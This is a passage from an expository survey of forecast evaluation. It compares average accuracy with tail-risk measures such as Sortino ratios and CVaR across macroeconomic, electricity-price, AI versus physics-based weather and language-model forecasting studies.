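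The later sample is short, with 13 quarters for GDP growth and unemployment and 17 for inflation and housing starts, according to the dates in the paper's tables, which differ slightly from those in its text. Goulet Coulombe calls these results suggestive, but they help show whether the forecasters that had been reliable stayed reliable. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, many did not. Kernel ridge regression and the professionals had the highest ratios before the pandemic, but afterwards their mean squared errors were 23% and 45% higher than the benchmark's, respectively. Only ridge regression beat the benchmark.

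The change was larger for inflation one quarter ahead. Before the pandemic, the professionals had an average gain of 25% and a ratio of 1.21. From 2021, their mean squared error was about two and a half times the benchmark's. The benchmark was unusually hard to beat in those years because it had been fitted to data going back to the 1970s, in which high inflation tended to persist. A neural network with separate parts for expectations, economic slack and commodity prices had the highest ratio before the pandemic, 2.00, and an average gain of 7% afterwards. Kernel ridge regression did worse than the benchmark before the pandemic but gained 12% afterwards.

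Negative Sortino ratios can mislead, because when the average gain is below zero, a larger shortfall brings the ratio closer to zero. In the later GDP sample, a model based on a few common economic factors had an average gain of −121% and a typical shortfall of about 148%. LightGBM did better on both measures, at −96% and about 101%, yet its Sortino ratio of −0.95 looks worse than the factor model's −0.82.

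### Why the rankings agreed in the M4 Competition

The same ratios can be calculated across many series instead of many quarters. Goulet Coulombe did this for the 48,000 monthly series of the M4 Competition. He calculated how much each of 15 methods improved on a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, using absolute errors scaled to make the series comparable. Apart from ties, the methods ranked in the same order by Sortino ratio as by average improvement. The competition's winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, came first on both, with an average improvement of 11.6% and a ratio of 0.20. The order changed slightly with a composite measure of accuracy, and the hybrid came fourth by average improvement and second by ratio.

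The rankings agreed because the methods' shortfalls, which are the denominators of the ratios, were similar enough for the average improvements to determine the order. Dividing each method's average improvement by its ratio gives a typical shortfall of roughly 58% for the top-ranked method and 69% for the method with the smallest average improvement, 4.8%.

Goulet Coulombe's explanation is that a method that does well on such varied series is unlikely to fail catastrophically on any one of them. The number of series matters too, because no single event can determine a method's shortfalls across 48,000 series, whereas the financial crisis could do so in 51 quarters of US data. Averaging the months within each series also reduces the effect of any single disastrous error.

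Some of the agreement also follows from the definition of the ratio, whose numerator is the average gain. Cerqueira and colleagues averaged only each method's worst tenth of series and found larger changes in the ranking on similar data. A method that does well across many ordinary series may not do well in a difficult setting. Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, found that several widely used neural-network designs did worse than a simple autoregression at trading futures.

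Forecasts of full distributions showed a sharper contrast between average accuracy and reliability. Goulet Coulombe compared models on five US series, at two horizons and over two overlapping periods. As a point forecaster, BART, which adds up many small decision trees, had a Sortino ratio of 1.62, the same as the neural network that did well on inflation. But its forecast distributions were sometimes very poor. For unemployment one quarter ahead, its RMSE was 13% below the benchmark's in the years to 2019, while its average logarithmic score was 1.87, compared with −0.18 for the best autoregression. The difference of 2.05 means that BART typically gave about an eighth as much probability density to what happened, a failure that no measure based on its point-forecast errors could have detected.

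### Electricity prices and battery profits

Serafin and Weron used a battery simulation to compare training losses, and a similar simulation can show whether the most accurate forecasts earn the most. Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, calculated what a battery owner would have earned using each of 192 sets of forecasts of German hourly prices between 2020 and 2024. In 2024, the average daily profit of a battery that charges in one hour ranged from €83 to €103 per megawatt-hour, depending on which set of forecasts the owner used.

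Forecast accuracy predicted these profits poorly. The rank correlation between profit and error was −0.17 for both RMSE and MAE, where −1 would mean that a more accurate forecast always earned more. For a battery that takes three hours to charge, the correlation was −0.35 for RMSE and −0.37 for MAE. If large errors had caused most of the lost profit, RMSE should have predicted profit better than MAE, but it did not.

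MAE, RMSE and CVaR don't measure whether a forecast has the right shape over the day. A forecast that is €40 too high in every hour scores very badly on all three, but it can still be used to choose the right hours to buy and sell. Maciejowska and colleagues give an example of two forecasts with an MAE of 9 and an RMSE of 10. The one that follows the daily pattern earns €24.68, and the other earns €0.16. The rank correlation between forecast and actual prices within each day was a much better guide to profit. Its correlation with profit was 0.80 for the faster battery and 0.89 for the slower one.

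If a forecast is within €5 of the actual price in every hour, buying in the hour with the lowest forecast price costs at most €10 more than buying in the cheapest hour, and the selling price is at most €10 below the highest available. A low worst error therefore guarantees a nearly perfect choice of hours, but forecasts with a high worst error can still lead to good choices. Selecting forecasts by CVaR is safe if the errors are small enough, but otherwise it rejects some forecasts that earn good profits.

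Other electricity studies have found that the most accurate forecast is not always the most profitable. In *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025), one method had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and market but did not earn the most. Improvements in accuracy did not appear to correlate with profit per trade on the European exchange EPEX, though the correlation was more visible in the Iberian and New England markets. *Price forecast valuation for the NYISO electricity market* reached a similar conclusion about power plants in New York. Such studies are hard to compare because, as *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) points out, researchers have no standard procedure for measuring a forecast's economic value.

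### When profit is a bad score

Judging forecasts by trading profit can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty. In one popular strategy, a trader uses the median forecast to choose the hours for buying and selling, then sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from quantiles of the forecast distribution. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, show that an honest forecast doesn't always earn the most. Suppose the limits are the 90% quantile for buying and the 10% quantile for selling, the two prices are independent, and the trade goes ahead only if the market accepts both orders. With the true distribution, the trade goes ahead 81% of the time. A forecast that is too wide might move the limits to the true 95% and 5% quantiles, which raises the figure to about 90%. If the extra trades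 make money, the exaggerated forecast earns more.

This casts doubt on one positive result, from *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions* (Serafin and Uniejewski, 2024), which compared several ways of choosing among nine models of German prices. Each day's trades used the model with the best score over the previous 30 days. At almost every setting, choosing by how often actual prices fell within the trading limits earned more per megawatt-hour than choosing by quantile loss. But an order is accepted when the price falls within the limits, and the score has no penalty for limits that are too wide. It therefore favours models that exaggerate uncertainty, and in this test exaggeration can increase earnings.

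Hirsch and Ziel also studied batteries whose owners plan with a full joint distribution of the day's prices and maximise either expected profit or a measure that includes its CVaR. Even then, very different forecasts can produce the same schedule and the same profit, so profit may not distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. This doesn't matter to a user who only needs the schedule, but a researcher who wants to know which model will still work after the battery or the market changes needs a proper score as well as the profit.

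### Errors at expensive moments

Researchers disagree about whether electricity costs justify giving large errors more weight. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) argues that in most electricity trading, costs and profits rise in proportion to the error, which favours MAE over RMSE. Messner, Pinson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Wind Power Forecasts*, likewise find almost no applications of wind forecasts where costs grow with the square of the error. Costs that grow in proportion to the error or jump at a threshold are far more common.

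*Assessing and Comparing Short Term Load Forecasting Performance* (2020) argues for squared error. It uses 200 simulated four-year sequences of demand forecast errors for a group of Finnish customers, with each error charged at the price of balancing power. The total cost depended mostly on the errors during a few price peaks, and on average it grew roughly with the square of the typical error.

That growth occurs because an electricity retailer pays for its total error, in which the errors for different groups of customers partly cancel, and not because large errors cost more per megawatt-hour. If the retailer's other errors have a standard deviation of 3 megawatts, adding an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt raises the total to 3.16, and adding one of 2 megawatts raises it to 3.61. Doubling the new error therefore almost quadruples the increase. The calculation leaves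 out the effect of very large errors on the balancing price, which would make those errors disproportionately expensive.

As with the flood gate, the most expensive errors needn't be the largest. An error of 1 megawatt-hour when the price of balancing power is €3,000 per megawatt-hour costs more than an error of 10 megawatt-hours when the price is €50. With a good forecasting model, though, errors can cost only €0.53 per house per year.

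The same study simulated batteries in 500 Finnish homes, where most of the savings came from reducing each month's highest demand. The MAE and RMSE of the demand forecasts predicted the savings almost equally well, with MAE slightly better. This was a weak test of the difference between them, because the study varied accuracy by multiplying each customer's errors by a constant, which changes MAE and RMSE by the same proportion. MAE calculated from only the 12 monthly peaks predicted savings almost as well as measures that used all 8,760 hours of the year. When a user knows which hours matter, a score based on those hours can be more useful than one based on the largest errors.

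Messner and colleagues give an example where the important cases are rare but the errors need not be large. A wind farm's operator wants to schedule maintenance for hours when the turbines produce nothing, which happened in 594 of 6,789 test hours. A statistical model trained on absolute error correctly predicted whether output would be zero in 6,193 hours, compared with 6,096 for a crude rule that predicts zero output whenever the forecast wind speed is below 3 metres per second. But the model identified just one of the 594 hours suitable for maintenance, while the crude rule identified 206.

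## AI and physics-based weather models on record-breaking extremes

In 2026 weather researchers disagreed about whether AI models can forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind. AI models now often have lower average errors than physics-based ones. But a model can have a low average error and still miss most of the cases that matter, as the wind-farm model did when it found only one of 594 usable hours. Which kind of model forecast record-breaking weather better depended on the score and on which data the researchers treated as the truth.

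Physics-based models solve equations for the motion and energy of the atmosphere. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and produce a forecast in minutes. Researchers usually compare AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

### Better on average, worse on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They divided the world's land outside Antarctica into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991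 times and the wind records 53,345 times.

Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models had a lower RMSE for wind. For only the record-breaking cases, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The results for 2018 were similar.

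The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the records were. Their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record exceeded the old one. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the equations in HRES have no such limit. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. Tandon (2026) reported in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, on the climate news site Carbon Brief, that AI models cannot forecast record-breaking weather as well as traditional ones.

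An RMSE calculated only on observed records ignores false alarms, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this problem and ran two further checks that take false alarms into account. In the first, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down so that it predicted records more or less often, then compared the share of observed records it predicted with the share of its record forecasts that came true. HRES did better than the AI models at every lead time. In the second, they considered only cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had the lower error.

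### The same records under three scores

In October 2026, Biegert and colleagues, a group that includes Zhang, tested how much the choice of score matters. They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's AI model Aurora, using forecasts one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analyses, which are estimates of the state of the atmosphere. The researchers also scored every model against these analyses, and took record values from 1979 to 2017, as Zhang and colleagues had.

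| Score | What it counts | Result on land |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on observed records only | Hits and misses | HRES was generally best at every lead time |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Hits, misses and false alarms | HRES was far worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora was generally best |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS after recalibration | How much the forecasts reveal about records | HRES was no longer consistently ahead |

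To recalibrate the forecasts, the researchers replaced each one with a distribution based on what had happened after similar forecasts for the same place and lead time. The method's only constraint is that a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution. A model therefore isn't penalized for consistently underestimating extremes, as long as its highest forecasts are followed by the highest temperatures. For example, a model that never forecasts more than 38 °C may still be useful if its forecasts of 38 °C are often followed by 41 °C.

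The same group had introduced this score in June. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied it to forecasts for 2020, one of the years that Zhang and colleagues had studied. GraphCast beat HRES for every type of monthly record at every lead time they tested. The score measures potential accuracy, because the forecasts are recalibrated on the same data used to test them. For Pangu-Weather and HRES, they also fitted the recalibration to 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020. The ranking stayed largely the same for the most extreme 1% of values.

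In the October study, the recalibrated forecasts of all four models contained similar amounts of information about records, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The models differed mainly in how often they forecast records, a difference that users can partly correct.

### Misses and false alarms

Biegert and colleagues report how often each model missed a record and how often its record forecasts were wrong. The table converts these rates into counts per 100 heat records that occurred on land, with all lead times combined.

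| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES caught almost twice as many heat records as Aurora but gave nine times as many false alarms. Scoring only the observed records counts HRES's 26 additional catches and ignores its 88 additional false alarms. Someone who acts directly on the forecasts is better off with HRES if a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and with Aurora if it does less. The ratio may well be higher than that for a service that warns elderly people about heat, and may be lower for a factory that has to shut down for every warning.

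Threshold-weighted squared error weighs misses against false alarms by a fixed rule. When the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record, on opposite sides, it penalizes a false alarm three times as much as a miss. The penalty for a miss is the square of the outcome's excess over the record, while the penalty for a false alarm is the square of the forecast's excess plus twice the product of that excess and the outcome's shortfall.

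The ratio can be much higher when the forecast and the outcome are at unequal distances from the record. If the forecast is 1 °C above the record and the outcome is 5 °C below it, the penalty is 1 + 2 × 1 × 5 = 11. If the forecast is 5 °C below and the outcome is 1 °C above, the penalty is only 1. This helps explain why false alarms made up 86% of HRES's penalty on heat records and misses only 6.5%. HRES had about twice as many false alarms as misses, so the average penalty for a false alarm must have been roughly six times that for a miss.

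Threshold-weighted squared error treats false alarms this way because it rewards forecasts of the mean. If the temperature will be either 2 °C above the record or 2 °C below it, forecasting the higher value scores better on average than forecasting no record only when a record is more than 75% likely. Only 35% of HRES's forecasts of heat records on land came true. Biegert and colleagues warn that the penalties don't represent economic costs and may not suit users who fear misses most. The score therefore shows that HRES forecasts the mean poorly, which matters little to someone who wants warnings.

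Even the result for observed records depends on which regions are included. With oceans and Antarctica included, Aurora had a lower squared error than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time. HRES went from forecasting 1.5 times as many heat records as occurred to forecasting about a third as many.

### How training on squared error mutes extremes

Developers often train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the mean, and many of the possible outcomes are more extreme than the mean. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 °C or 42 °C and the record is 40 °C, a forecast of 39 °C minimises the expected squared error. A model that forecasts 39 °C in such situations will miss every record, even if it estimates the probability of a record correctly.

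In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove that even a perfect forecast of the mean underpredicts outcomes selected for being extreme. Raising the selection threshold never reduces the underprediction. For example, suppose possible temperatures follow a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. Outcomes above 40 °C average 41.1 °C, which is 3.1 °C higher than a forecast of 38 °C. Outcomes above 42 °C average 42.7 °C, which is 4.7 °C higher than the same forecast. The growing errors that Zhang and colleagues found are therefore not enough to show that AI models have a cap.

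HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it forecasts one possible future rather than the mean. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing it with a forecast of the mean is unfair and may account for at least some of the reported weakness of AI models.

But that can't be the whole explanation, because a single realistic scenario has no inherent advantage on record days. Suppose a forecaster draws one scenario at random from the normal distribution above. On days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, the scenario is, like the mean forecast, 3.1 °C too low on average, because the draw doesn't depend on what will happen. Its RMSE on those days is higher than that of the mean forecast, because the draw adds an error of its own.

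HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days, leaned towards extremes, or benefited from the data chosen as the truth. The AI models may also have fallen short of an ideal mean forecast, as the theory of a soft cap implies. Over land in 2022, HRES leaned towards extremes for heat but forecast about the right number of cold and wind records.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

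Comparing ensembles is one way to avoid comparing a mean with a scenario. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, that represent different possible futures. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%.

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022 from two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They tested the ECMWF ensemble both as issued and with the kind of statistical corrections that weather services commonly apply. They used ECMWF's analyses as the true temperatures. The table shows the results for record-breaking heat.

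| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF with corrections | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The Brier score is better evidence than the share of records above every member because it counts every case, including false alarms. The share counts only observed records, and an ensemble can lower it by spreading its members too widely. The corrected ECMWF ensemble did as well as WeatherNext 2 on that share but forecast too many records. Only 72 occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2 and 148 for the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble.

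The AI models also had lower errors than the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble on the type of score that had favoured HRES. Wessel and colleagues calculated the RMSE on observed records alone, using each ensemble's mean as its forecast. Depending on the lead time, the RMSE ranged from 1.4 to 2.9 °C for the AI models and the corrected ensemble, and from 2.8 to 4.1 °C for the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble. These are all forecasts of the mean, so the comparison is fairer than one with HRES, but it still ignores false alarms.

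Another of their results is the closest to a comparison by CVaR. It covers all days and selects only the cases in which the ensemble mean was off by more than 2 °C (a squared error above 4 K²). Both AI models made such errors less often than the ECMWF ensemble, and those they did make were smaller on average.

Together, these two findings imply that the AI models had a lower CVaR of squared errors than ECMWF at one tail level, where ECMWF's tail contains exactly its misses of more than 2 °C. If those misses are a tenth of its forecasts, for example, the level is 90% and ECMWF's CVaR is the average of their squared errors. An AI model's worst tenth contains fewer misses of more than 2 °C, their average squared error is lower, and the rest are smaller misses, so its CVaR must be lower. This reasoning doesn't extend to higher levels, where only the largest errors count, and it concerns errors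 in general rather than errors on record days.

### Far beyond the record

A new record may beat the old one by only a tenth of a degree, which is a weak test of whether a model can forecast unprecedented weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore measured how far each outcome went beyond the record, in units of the year-to-year standard deviation of the highest (or lowest) value for that place and month. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's ensemble over land in 2022, using records from 1979 to 2021. Their main score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, with the threshold set first at the record and then increasingly far beyond it.

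For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' scores were 18% to 34% better than ECMWF's at the record and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Ten days ahead, they were 2% to 10% better at the record and 26% to 46% better at two standard deviations beyond it. For cold two days ahead, they were 34% to 41% better at the record and 20% to 42% better at two standard deviations beyond it. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that AI models are generally unable to forecast beyond past extremes.

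However, the improvement for heat came mostly from fewer false alarms. At the record threshold, 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in two-day forecasts came from cases in which no record occurred. Only 28 of the 5,129 heat records were more than two standard deviations beyond the old record, and some of these came from neighbouring places or times in the same heatwave. On those 28 cases alone, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than ECMWF's, although its threshold-weighted score over all cases was 61% better. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such extreme heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred.

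The results for extreme cold are better evidence that AI models can forecast the events themselves. On the 203 cold records that broke the old ones by more than two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2 had an average threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.38, about half the 0.74 of ECMWF's ensemble.

### Which data count as the truth

Researchers check forecasts against estimates that combine observations with a physical model, because no instrument measures the temperature in every cell. They mostly use ECMWF's analyses or ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with an older version of its model. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 heat records in the analyses for 2022 and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

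In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analyses. They point out that this put HRES at a slight disadvantage, because the AI models' starting conditions included observations from up to nine hours after the start of the forecast, compared with three hours for HRES. They also checked HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same data, but those data were HRES's own analyses.

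Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table shows the RMSE, in °C, of forecasts made two days ahead for the same set of heat records.

| Model | Errors measured against ERA5 | Errors measured against ECMWF's analyses |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
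| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

HRES was the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the analyses. The ranking also reversed for cold records. It reversed for heat records too when the researchers considered only cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, so the result of one of Zhang and colleagues' additional checks also depends on the choice of data.

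The comparisons of ensembles also depend on which dataset is used as the truth. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5, ECMWF's ensemble had a better Brier score than both AI models on heat records 72 hours ahead. An AI model trained on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern, beating ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5 but not when scored against the analyses. AI models seem to learn the peculiarities of their training data, especially in mountains, where ERA5 and the analyses differ most.

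Weather station readings are a more neutral test because neither AI model trained on them directly, although they help to produce both ERA5 and the analyses. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than ECMWF's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. These gains are smaller than the 24% measured against the analyses, but they are the strongest evidence that the AI advantage on record heat is real.

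All three October studies used 2022 for their main comparisons, so they agree partly because they cover the same heatwaves. Hundreds of thousands of records can come from a few dozen weather events, and Biegert and colleagues warn that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the intervals were calculated as if the scores were independent.

Zhang and colleagues' finding has held up best for wind. In the 2020 comparison, HRES had the lowest error on observed wind records, whichever data the researchers used to select the records or measure the errors. Among the ensembles, one AI model was worse than ECMWF's on wind records from the start, and two others lost their advantage over it in ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond the record. Zhang and colleagues expect AI ensembles to have trouble with unprecedented weather too, because they are trained on the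 same historical data. The team is now testing them, according to Physics World.

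## Language models as forecasters: failures that bounded scores miss

Researchers usually test language models as forecasters by asking them yes-or-no questions and averaging the Brier scores, which can't exceed 1 on any question. More capable models tend to do better by this measure. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that the ranking can reverse when the score also counts how far off a forecast is.

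### More capable models, worse distributions

Merrill and colleagues tested 29 models from seven companies, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In their main test, computer players competed in Freeciv, a strategy game about building empires. The researchers froze each game, gave the language models a written report on the state of the game world and asked what would happen later. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans would have more money than before. For others, the models forecast a number by giving five quantiles (10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%). The researchers joined these into a full distribution and scored it with the CRPS.

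They then calculated the rank correlation ρ between capability and accuracy, where a positive ρ means more capable models forecast better. For the yes-or-no questions, ρ was +0.45. For the numerical forecasts, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest. The 95% interval at the longest horizon runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so that result is weak evidence on its own. Many of the models are also closely related, but the correlation stayed negative in all 10,000 random selections of one model from each of 16 families.

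The yes-or-no questions and the numerical ones were different items, so the format might have caused the reversal. To check, Merrill and colleagues took the numerical forecasts of four quantities that often fall during a game (money, territory, population and number of cities) and calculated from each the probability that the outcome would exceed the median across game worlds. ρ was +0.50 for the Brier scores of these probabilities and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same numerical forecasts.

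### Growth that stops

The four quantities can grow increasingly fast and then collapse. To separate the effects of the growth and the collapse, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which cases rise exponentially until a public-health measure brings them down. The models received the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The control data grew linearly before the same kind of sudden drop. The researchers then tested the models on real data, also without labels.

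| Data | ρ between capability and accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Influenza, recent US data | +0.14 |
| Influenza, explosive epidemics of 1919–1951 | +0.22 |

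The control shows that a collapse alone doesn't cause the reversal. An appendix to the paper describes the control as having no correlation rather than a positive one, but there is no reversal either way. Merrill and colleagues didn't test accelerating growth that never stops. More capable models might well do better there, because they follow the trend more closely.

Measles is the strongest real-world case because the researchers used every state and season with adequate records, 1,339 in all, whereas they chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that the trend had broken. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (ρ = +0.64) but worse at 12 weeks. Neither influenza result differs significantly from zero, and the older data covered only seven models. Merrill and colleagues attribute the lack of a reversal to flu's less explosive growth, which fits their theory but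 doesn't confirm it.

The loss of accuracy comes from the upper quantiles. In the games, the correlation between capability and accuracy at the 90% quantile fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation at the 10% quantile stayed flat. More capable models detect the growth and raise their upper quantiles to follow it. When growth stops, those quantiles are far too high.

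Even so, outcomes exceeded the models' upper quantiles too often. At the longest horizon in the games, only 61% of outcomes fell below the 90% quantile, and for measles 16 weeks ahead only 21% did. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a later paper on forecasting simulated worlds, also reports upper quantiles that are too low at longer timescales. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% but did worse on the size of their errors, because their occasional overestimates were enormous. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6's output on prices in Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend. The median forecast was about seven million times too high.

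Both a model's size and its later training contribute to these failures. Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each in its original form and in the "instruct" form that Meta trained further to follow instructions. On simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, the further training raised the median CRPS from 190 to 230 for the smaller model and from 680 to 23,000 for the larger one. The instruct version's CRPS was more than ten times the original's on 41% of the series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. This never happened on series with straight-line growth.

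How much this matters in practice depends partly on what users tell the model. When the researchers named the country and start date, the correlation for Covid-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Telling the models in one sentence that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the correlation for measles at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and period made no difference for hyperinflation, although models asked directly about those episodes identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. The reversal may not extend to the stronger models released since the study.

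### What a single threshold leaves out

Suppose an outbreak ends with 500 cases a week. Forecaster X gave an 80% chance of 500 and a 20% chance of 5,000. Forecaster Y gave a 90% chance of 500 and a 10% chance of 500,000.

| Score | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for "more than 1,000 cases" | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CRPS | 180 | 4,995 |

Y does better on the Brier score because it gave a lower probability to the wrong side of the threshold. The Brier score does not depend on how far beyond the threshold Y's high scenario lay, whereas the CRPS adds a penalty for every case between 500 and 500,000. The logarithmic score has no upper limit, but Y would also do better on it at this single threshold, by 0.11 to 0.22.

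On the measles data, Merrill and colleagues tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes, and more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so most of these models' extra error under the CRPS must come from case counts that few outbreaks reached. Merrill and colleagues recommend using either a score such as the CRPS or Brier scores at several high thresholds, but to reveal the problem here, those thresholds would have to be higher than the ones they tried.

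Merrill and colleagues exposed the failure by using a different loss, the CRPS, and averaging it over all cases. They never selected the worst cases, so these results are not about CVaR. Taking the CVaR of the Brier scores would still not have accounted for the distance beyond the threshold.

For a few models, though, the published averages differ enough to determine the CVaR ranking too. When forecasting measles cases 16 weeks ahead, three Mistral models averaged a CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning each averaged more than 100,000. Since CVaR at the 90% level lies between the average and ten times the average, it is at most about 4,200 for the Mistral models and more than 100,000 for the other three.

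### The worst tenth of the questions

One recent evaluation of language models does define a CVaR. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe EvoForesight, a system that searches the web, forecasts the next day's events and learns from the results. They average the worst 10% of the logarithmic losses on multiple-choice questions, because the overall mean "can hide catastrophic single-question losses". This average is the CVaR at the 90% level, except that they round up the number of questions in the worst 10%.

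Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving the correct option a probability of 80% on ninety of them and 20% on the other ten. Now suppose the forecaster becomes overconfident on one of those ten and gives the correct option 0.1% instead of 20%.

| Score | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, mean | 0.100 | 0.104 | 4% |
| Brier, worst 10% | 0.640 | 0.676 | 6% |
| Logarithmic, mean | 0.362 | 0.415 | 15% |
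| Logarithmic, worst 10% | 1.609 | 2.139 | 33% |

The confident miss raises the tail average ten times as much as the mean in absolute terms. The percentage increase changes more when we switch from the Brier score to the logarithmic score than when we switch from the mean to the tail average.

Chen and colleagues don't report their tail statistic for any system, so readers can't tell from the paper whether it would change the ranking. Their main ranking compares systems in pairs on each question and counts only which one had the lower loss, so a system that does far worse than its rival is penalized no more than one that does slightly worse.

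Their other results may show what such a ranking can hide. They ran five systems on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. One of them, MiroFlow, answered 69.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70.3% to 72.3% for the others, and its Brier score was only slightly worse. On numerical questions, its relative interval score, which has no upper limit, was 4.15, while the others scored about 0.9 (lower is better). Either a few enormous errors or many moderate ones could produce that gap, and a tail average would help distinguish the two. However, the worst tenth would be a small sample. The accuracies all match multiples of 1/256, which suggests that there were 256 multiple-choice questions, with only 26 in the worst tenth.

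To keep the logarithmic loss finite, researchers often treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. This caps both the loss and its CVaR at 6.9. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, proves that the capped score is no longer proper. When an event has a 1-in-2,000 chance, a forecaster who calls it impossible gets the same loss as one who reports the true probability if the event happens, and a slightly smaller loss if it doesn't. The cap therefore rewards false certainty about the rare events that a tail score should help with.

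### Skill on rare events

The average Brier score is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. Always reporting these base rates gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 on the coin tosses and 0.0475 on the rare events. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but reports the base rate on the coin tosses, for an average of 0.125. Another reports the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster gets the better score because its gain of 0.10 on the coin tosses is larger than the 0.0475 available on the rare events.

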